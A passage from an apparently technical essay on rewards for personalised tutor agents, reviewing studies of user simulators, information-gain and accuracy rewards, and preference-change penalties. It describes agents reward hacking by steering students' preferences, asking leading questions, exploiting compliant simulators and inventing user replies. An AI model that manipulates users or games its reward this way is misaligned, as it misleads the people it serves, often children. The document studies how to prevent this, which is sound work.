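Rewriting the instructions is the easiest remedy, but it can make the simulator less like people. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues revised one simulator's prompt based on their findings, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Other researchers have therefore trained the simulator itself.

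Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, reward a simulator for staying in character as a patient, a student or a chat partner. Simulated people often don't: a patient with depression may become cheerful after a single reply. The researchers use a language model as judge and define three scores:

- the share of lines that fit the persona in the prompt
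- the share of lines that don't contradict the speaker's earlier lines
- the share of questions about the persona that a reader of the conversation so far would answer correctly, checked after every turn

Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%, but a long conversation may still contain many lapses. For example, if a simulated student contradicts its persona in 20% of its lines and training cuts this to 9%, the chance of at least one contradiction in ten independent lines falls from 89% to 61%. One line such as "I learn best when I can actually do things" may be enough to change the user model's belief.

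The scores also differ in how well they would detect a student who gives in. In the photosynthesis lesson, a judge could reasonably find that all the student's lines fit the persona, since someone who likes stories can still say "I'm all for it!" about a model of a plant. The third score is stricter, because halfway through the lesson a reader might well answer that this student likes hands-on work, and the simulator would lose points. That makes it the best of the three for training a student to keep its preference visible. But none of the scores accounts for how hard the other speaker is pushing, so a simulator could average a high score in easy conversations and still give way under pressure.

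In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a simulator to be hard to tell apart from a particular person. A judge sees some of that person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. The simulator's reward rises with its rating up to 5, then stays level. The researchers added this limit because early versions learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. When people made the same comparison, they picked the simulator's reply 57% of the time in chats with AI assistants and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions.

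A simulator could pass this test at every turn and still agree too often. Suppose 60% of children accept a certain proposal. If the judge rates acceptance as the more typical reply, the simulator gets the highest reward by accepting every time, which raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 100%. The person's earlier messages would prevent this only if they showed how firmly that person sticks to a request.

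A third project reports a result that looks like the answer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, trained a small model on 21.4 million recorded interactions and then on a range of social tasks. Its reactions to the τ-bench agent scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, while separate groups of people scored 93.5 against each other. For each kind of behaviour, such as complaining or changing approach, the score compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

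100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o changes approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people, which gives it a score of 61. A simulator that changed approach in exactly 8.4% of its turns would score 100, even if it did so at random. The result for *ODYSSIM* therefore shows that the model reacts about as often as people do, but does not show whether it reacts to the same things.

For a tutor, a more direct measure would be

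objection gap = rate of objections to unwanted proposals − rate of objections to wanted ones

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues use a similar difference to measure whether simulated users complain more after an agent makes an error. If children object to 40% of the proposals they don't want and 5% of those they do, their gap is 35 points. A simulated student that objects to 5% of both has a gap of zero. To test the effect of pressure, researchers can have the teacher repeat each proposal two or three times and check whether the gap shrinks faster for the simulated student than for children.

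### What experiments with people can add

Conversations with AI can change what people say they think, but the measured changes are modest. In experiments by Frantzi and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, the average shifts were at most about a tenth of the scale. The simulated student in the playdough lesson switched from one learning style to the other in two replies.

This suggests that people's preferences are harder to move than the simulated student's, but the comparison is loose. The adults in these studies were considering feminism and moral dilemmas, and a child may care much less whether a lesson on the heart uses a story or playdough. The averages also don't show how far each person moved. A shift of one point in ten could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other.

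Both experiments used ordinary assistants given written instructions, not agents trained on an entropy reward. Wan and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Ozolcer and Bae did train agents with such rewards but tested them only on simulated users, so how much these agents would steer real people is unknown.

An experiment to find out would need a fair number of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

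n = 16σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in their ratings. If σ is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, an effect of 0.96, the largest that Frantzi and colleagues found, needs about 70 people in each group. An effect of 0.37, which they measured for a model with no assigned position, needs about 470.

A smaller study could first check how compliant the simulated student is compared with real children. The developer would show a lesson to children who prefer stories, stop where the teacher proposes an experiment, and ask what they would say next. The simulated student would reply at the same point. With 100 children, the standard error of the share who accept the experiment would be at most 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 30% from 95%.

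Some children should also take whole lessons, because a child may accept the first experiment out of politeness but lose patience by the fourth. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends a similar division of work, with simulators covering many tasks and people repeating a smaller set of easy and hard ones. For a tutor, the hard tasks are lessons with children who keep asking for a story.

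## Changing the training so that steering does not pay

A more realistic simulated student makes steering harder to learn, but the reward may still favour it. Wan and colleagues report that accuracy rewards resolved the controlling behaviour in their teaching task. With such a reward, the agent no longer benefits from producing a confident belief by misleading the user model or leading the student, as long as it can't alter the label. It can't do so in simulation, because the program fixes the label before the first turn.

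The July 2025 text contains some evidence that accuracy rewards teach an agent to ask. By the third turn of the DiffAcc teacher's lessons, the user model identified the student's type with over 90% accuracy, compared with about 70% in the baseline's lessons. Yet the DiffAcc teacher won only 57% of its personalisation comparisons with the baseline. It apparently learned what students liked but did not always teach that way. This makes sense, because the accuracy reward is for learning the student's type, and the task reward does not depend on it.

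The drawback is lower conversation quality. In the July text, Acc won 12.7% of its quality comparisons with the baseline, DiffAcc 28.2% and DiffLogAcc 54.4%. DiffLogAcc was the only one of the six rewards to beat the baseline on both quality and personalisation, although this is based on one reported result per reward.

An accuracy reward also needs a balanced mix of users. Suppose 95% of students like hands-on work, but the user model starts every lesson at 50/50. A teacher who always pushes the user model's belief to 95% for hands-on work earns 0.495 nats on average from DiffLogAcc. An honest question that students answer correctly 90% of the time earns 0.368. The push earns more because it moves the user model's belief to the true share of each type, which is where the belief should have started. Drawing the two types equally often in training removes this advantage.

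### Labels that the agent can change

Outside simulation, somebody has to supply the true type, and when they do so matters as much as how accurate it is.

| Source of the label | When it is fixed | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type in a simulated student's prompt | Before the conversation | No |
| A form the student fills in first | Before the conversation | No |
| Choices the student made with other teachers | Before the conversation | No |
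| Clicks and final choices | During or after it | Yes |
| Ratings of the lesson | After it | Yes |

Wan and colleagues suggest clicks and final choices as data for training a user model. To see the danger of using them as labels, suppose that half of the students like stories, and the teacher pushes every belief to 95% for hands-on work. If a share c of the story students then choose an experiment, DiffLogAcc gives an average of

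−0.830 + 1.472c

This exceeds the 0.368 for an honest question when c is above about 81%. Few teachers could change that many children's tastes in ten turns, but students can click on something without their tastes having changed. If the lesson ends with a menu of three experiments, every student who clicks will click on an experiment. The steering teacher then earns 0.642, and the user model appears in the records to be right about every student.

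Training the user model on old clicks is safer because the new agent cannot alter them. But those clicks may still reflect an earlier agent's influence. If that agent mostly offered experiments, the user model will learn that children who say "Okay" usually like experiments. A new agent can then earn rewards by getting children to say "Okay".

An early label with some errors is better than a more accurate one that the agent can influence. If students of every type fill in the form wrongly 10% of the time, the average reward from DiffAcc shrinks by 20%, but pushing every student toward the same type still earns an average reward of zero. The form's main drawback is that it goes out of date. A developer can allow for real changes of mind by asking again in neutral words between lessons and using the new answer only for the next lesson.

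If a form can be used to collect the user's type, the agent may not need a curiosity reward. The reward is more useful when there are many relevant facts. In the exercise task, for example, each user has 20 attributes, and a fixed rule uses these to pick one of eight strategies. In such cases, the developer can collect full profiles from the people who help with training and let the agent question everyone else.

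### Rewarding useful answers to questions

Three methods published in 2026 reward an agent for asking questions whose answers turn out to be informative. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested one of them, CIGAsk, on ambiguous questions about financial tables and texts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help other agents by questioning those agents' customers. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers travel planning, programming and customer service.

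Let h be the conversation so far, q the agent's question and r the user's reply. The rewards for one exchange are:

- CIGAsk: ln P_ref(y* | h, q, r) − ln P_ref(y* | h, q)
- Deng and colleagues: [ln P(g* | h, q, r) − ln P(g* | h)] / L
- InfoPO: [ln P(x | h, q, r) − ln P(x | h, q)] / L

y* is the correct answer, g* is the user's true goal, and x is the agent's next action. P_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model, while the other two methods use the model being trained. L is the length of the goal or action in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes.

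| Method | Does the reward use the truth? | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Yes, the correct answer | 0.795 for matching the correct answer (maximum 1) | 0.744 without this reward |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes, the true goal | 27.3% of tasks completed | 23.6% with no clarifying questions |
| InfoPO | Only through the task reward | Average score of 0.455 | 0.312 without the task reward |

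CIGAsk and the method of Deng and colleagues are both grounded, so an agent earns nothing for making a model certain of the wrong answer. They differ in what they compare the reply with. CIGAsk includes the agent's question on both sides of the comparison, so a leading question can earn more than an open one. Suppose a teacher asks a student who likes stories, "So you'd like an experiment?", and the frozen model treats the guess as evidence, giving stories a probability of only 5%. If the student agrees, the probability stays at 5% and the teacher loses nothing. If the student objects, it rises to 95%, a gain of 2.94 nats, which CIGAsk caps at 2.0. An open question that moved the probability from 50% to 95% would earn only 0.64.

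The formula of Deng and colleagues compares the probability with its value before the question. With the same numbers, and ignoring L, the teacher loses 2.30 nats for misleading a compliant student and gets the same 0.64 for an objection as for an answer to an open question. DiffLogAcc also makes this comparison, so it is the better starting point for a tutor. CIGAsk's final-answer reward would discourage some misleading guesses, but only if the final answer depends on getting the user's meaning right.

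The evidence for freezing the scoring model is mixed. When Li and colleagues let the learning model score itself, the result fell from 0.795 to 0.607, but Deng and colleagues did the same and still saw steady gains. Freezing can't replace a label, since teachers with an entropy reward steered even when Wan and colleagues froze the user model.

Deng and colleagues also state an assumption that steering can break. They derive their reward from Bayes' rule on the condition that the user's goal is fixed before the question. Without that condition, and leaving out L, the reward has two parts:

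ln [P(r | g*, h, q) / P(r | h, q)] + ln [P(g* | h, q) / P(g* | h)]

The left-hand part measures how well the reply distinguishes the true goal from others. It is close to zero for a proposal that almost everyone accepts. The right-hand part measures how much the question itself changed the chance of that goal, and is zero when the goal is fixed. If a persuasive proposal raises the share of students who want experiments from 50% to 90%, and the label comes afterwards, the right-hand part adds 0.588 nats for every student who then wants them.

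Even when the simulated user's goals are fixed, an agent can exploit a helpful simulator. In early experiments by Deng and colleagues, the simulated customer answered vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal, so the agent learned to keep asking whether the customer wanted to add anything else. The researchers then trained the agent with a stricter customer who answered such questions with replies like "No, that's all." To train a tutor, the simulated student has to turn down unwanted proposals as well as vague questions.

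During CIGAsk's training, the model also sometimes asked a question and then wrote a plausible answer itself instead of waiting for the user, much as the photosynthesis teacher invented replies. CIGAsk has a separate reward for deciding when to ask: it adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. Removing this reward roughly doubled the share of questions that failed, mostly because the model invented an answer or restated the request. CIGAsk also subtracts 0.3 for malformed questions, and a tutor's training program could penalise invented replies in the same way.

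InfoPO doesn't need labels, which makes it attractive for use with real users. A teacher who insists on experiments whatever the student says would earn little reward, because the student's reply doesn't change what the teacher does next. But a teacher could propose an experiment, wait for "Sure!" and then begin. The reply would change the teacher's next line, so agreement would earn a reward even if the student preferred stories.

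Kong and colleagues rely on the task reward to prevent such behaviour. They compare several attempts at the same task and reduce the weight of the information reward when the task reward clearly separates good attempts from bad ones. The information reward counts most when all the attempts get the same task reward. The teaching task may be close to this case, since a steered lesson and an honest one can earn the same task reward.

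The checks for reward hacking covered vague questions but not leading ones. Of the turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were vague. Without the adjustable weight, the shares were about equal, at 32.3% and 31.2%. One of the training environments, PersuadeGym, rewards an agent for arguing for a given opinion, so grounding a reward in the task outcome helps only if the user wants that outcome.

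### A task reward that depends on the student

The DiffAcc teacher's results suggest that the task reward should depend on using the student's type to teach, not only on learning it. A judge who knows the type could score how well the lesson explained the topic, and the program could multiply that score by another for whether the lesson used the right style. The teacher would then earn little reward for talking about stories in a lesson that barely mentions photosynthesis.

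This penalizes false certainty however the teacher reaches it, provided that the label is fixed in advance. The best evidence comes from the exercise task, where the entropy rewards raised success. However, the reward for a correct match has to be large enough to outweigh the entropy reward. In the earlier example, where steering cut the chance of a match from 90% to 50%, a match must be worth more than about 2.7 points to outweigh DiffEnt at the teaching task's weight of 9. With Ent, which applies on every turn, a match must be worth more than about 36 points in a ten-turn dialogue.

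A curiosity reward is still useful alongside a task reward of this kind, since the DiffAcc agent in the exercise task did much better than the agent with only the task reward.

### Removing the reward for certainty alone

A developer without labels can at least reduce the reward an agent gets for certainty. Setting the final potential to zero, as Grześ proposes, cancels the bonus that DiffEnt otherwise leaves at the end of a lesson. In principle, the teacher then gains nothing overall from a confident belief, however it produced that belief. The change needs almost no extra computing. But it doesn't give the teacher an incentive to listen, and none of the studies above tested it on a dialogue agent.

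The final subtraction may also work poorly early in training. Wan and colleagues use generalised advantage estimation to pass later rewards back to earlier turns. A separate value model predicts future rewards, and a setting, λ, determines how much the training relies on those predictions. With λ below 1, a reward nine turns later has less influence on the first turn unless the value model predicts it. Suppose that λ is 0.95, the value model still predicts zero everywhere, and the teacher brings the belief to 95% in the first turn of ten. The subtraction should cancel the reward for that turn exactly, but about 0.15 nats remain, or 1.3 points at a weight of 9. The training can therefore encourage steering until the value model learns to predict the subtraction.

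The developer can remove another source of reward by hiding the teacher's proposals from the user model, as an auditor does when rescoring a transcript. Short answers need context, so the developer can show the user model only open questions from a fixed list, together with the student's answers, and leave the belief unchanged after everything else. A student may still answer an open question by asking for an experiment because the teacher has talked them into experiments, so the developer should have the question asked before any proposal is made.

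None of the experiments described here trained a tutor this way. Wan and colleagues included a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but their teachers still steered.

### Asking only when the answer matters

Another weakness of an information reward is that it also rewards the agent for learning facts it can't use. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that values a question by how much the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next. The assistant estimates the value of acting now and the value of acting after an answer, subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time from the second, and asks only if the second is still higher.

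Suppose a lesson is worth 1 if it suits the student and 0 otherwise, and students name their real preference 90% of the time. If the teacher thinks the student is equally likely to prefer hands-on work or stories, the lesson's expected value is 0.5 without asking and 0.9 after asking, so the question is worth 0.4. Now suppose the teacher is already 95% sure that the student prefers hands-on work. If the student asks for stories, that probability falls only to 68%, and an experiment is still the best choice. The question is worth nothing because neither answer would change the lesson, but an entropy reward would still reward asking it, since it reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.080 nats.

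Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also outperformed an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's when the assistant's answer ended the conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, that version asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

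REVOIR reduces the risk of steering partly because it involves no training. It plans with an existing model during the conversation, so it does not run a long search for phrases that make a user model certain. However, it needs extra computing at each turn to generate possible goals, answers and actions. It also plans only one step ahead, so it may undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

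The method would not fix the teaching task by itself. The agent wouldn't ask about the student's learning style, because knowing it would add almost nothing to the task reward. REVOIR also estimates success from its own belief about what the user wants. A developer who used that estimate as a training reward would again give the agent an incentive to shift the belief toward wants that are easy to satisfy, and should calculate the reward from the student's recorded type instead.

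Expecting users to correct mistakes can also be risky. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on them to object. This saves effort with adults who say what is wrong, but a child who accepts whatever the teacher proposes would not be asked the question that might have revealed their preference.

### Penalising changes in preference

Even with a fixed label, an agent may earn more task reward by changing students' tastes. Carroll and colleagues addressed this problem in recommender systems by adding three equally weighted scores for each recommendation. One score used the user's current preferences, another used their initial preferences, and the third used the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

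| Training of the recommender that planned ahead | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the recommender's engagement by about 30%, but the items it led people to choose suited the preferences they had started with. These users were simulated, and the researchers knew exactly how their preferences changed. When they estimated the changes from past choices instead, training with the penalty still worked well, with a score of 5.61 on starting preferences. The estimates were less reliable for detecting steering, since they put the unpenalised recommender's score on starting preferences at 1.28 when it was really −0.08.

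A developer could apply this to a tutor by comparing each student's preference after the lesson with what it would have been after a lesson from a neutral teacher. This requires data from real students or a simulator in which students' preferences can change. The penalty would always be zero for Wan and colleagues' simulated students, because their types are fixed.

It is harder to decide which changes are acceptable. Suppose a girl avoids experiments because an earlier one went wrong. A patient teacher helps her try again, and she finds she enjoys them. A penalty based on her starting preference would apply to this success as well as to the playdough teacher's steering. Using a neutral teacher as the standard would also penalise the success, because that teacher might never have suggested the experiment. Carroll and colleagues define a few changes that they trust and treat large departures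 from those as suspicious. They accept that this method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

For a tutor, the developer shouldn't make that choice alone. A student might say before the course that they want to become more comfortable with experiments, and the penalty could then exempt that change. Young children can't always judge this for themselves, so parents or the school may have to decide. Whoever decides should do so before seeing how the agent changes people, because students who have come to like experiments will probably approve of the change.

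### If trustworthy labels are available

A label is trustworthy if somebody fixed it before the conversation and the agent had no influence on it. With such labels, the developer should take these steps in order:

1. Store each user's label where the agent can't alter it, and train on equal numbers of each type.
2. Make the task reward depend on the label. Without this, the agent may learn what users want and then ignore it.
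3. If the agent still asks too little, add DiffLogAcc. Keep the penalties for wrong beliefs, but give every type a minimum probability, such as 1%, so that a single misreading doesn't dominate training.
4. Choose the final model by how well it serves the worst-served type in fresh conversations, not by its curiosity reward.
5. Measure people's preferences before and after conversations with the trained agent and with a neutral one. Add a penalty for preference change if the agent causes changes that users, or those responsible for them, would reject.

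### If trustworthy labels are not available

The developer should first try to get some. A short form for a few hundred volunteers is cheap compared with training a language model, and moderate errors in their answers matter less than labels the agent can influence. If that isn't enough for training, the options from safest to riskiest are:

1. Have the product ask about the preference in fixed words, show users the answer it recorded, and let them change it. If one question is enough, the agent needs no curiosity reward.
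2. If the agent has to ask several questions, let it weigh the value of each one during the conversation, as REVOIR does, without training it to become certain.
3. If training is unavoidable, use DiffEnt with a small weight in the first few turns only. Set the final potential to zero, and update the belief only after answers to open questions. Avoid Ent and InfoGain.

Even with all these restrictions, DiffEnt needs testing on users whose types the developer knows. Two hundred labelled users of each type would be enough to detect a failure as large as the one in the teaching task. A developer who can't collect that many labels can't tell whether the agent is finding out what users want or deciding it for them, and should not train on a reward for certainty.
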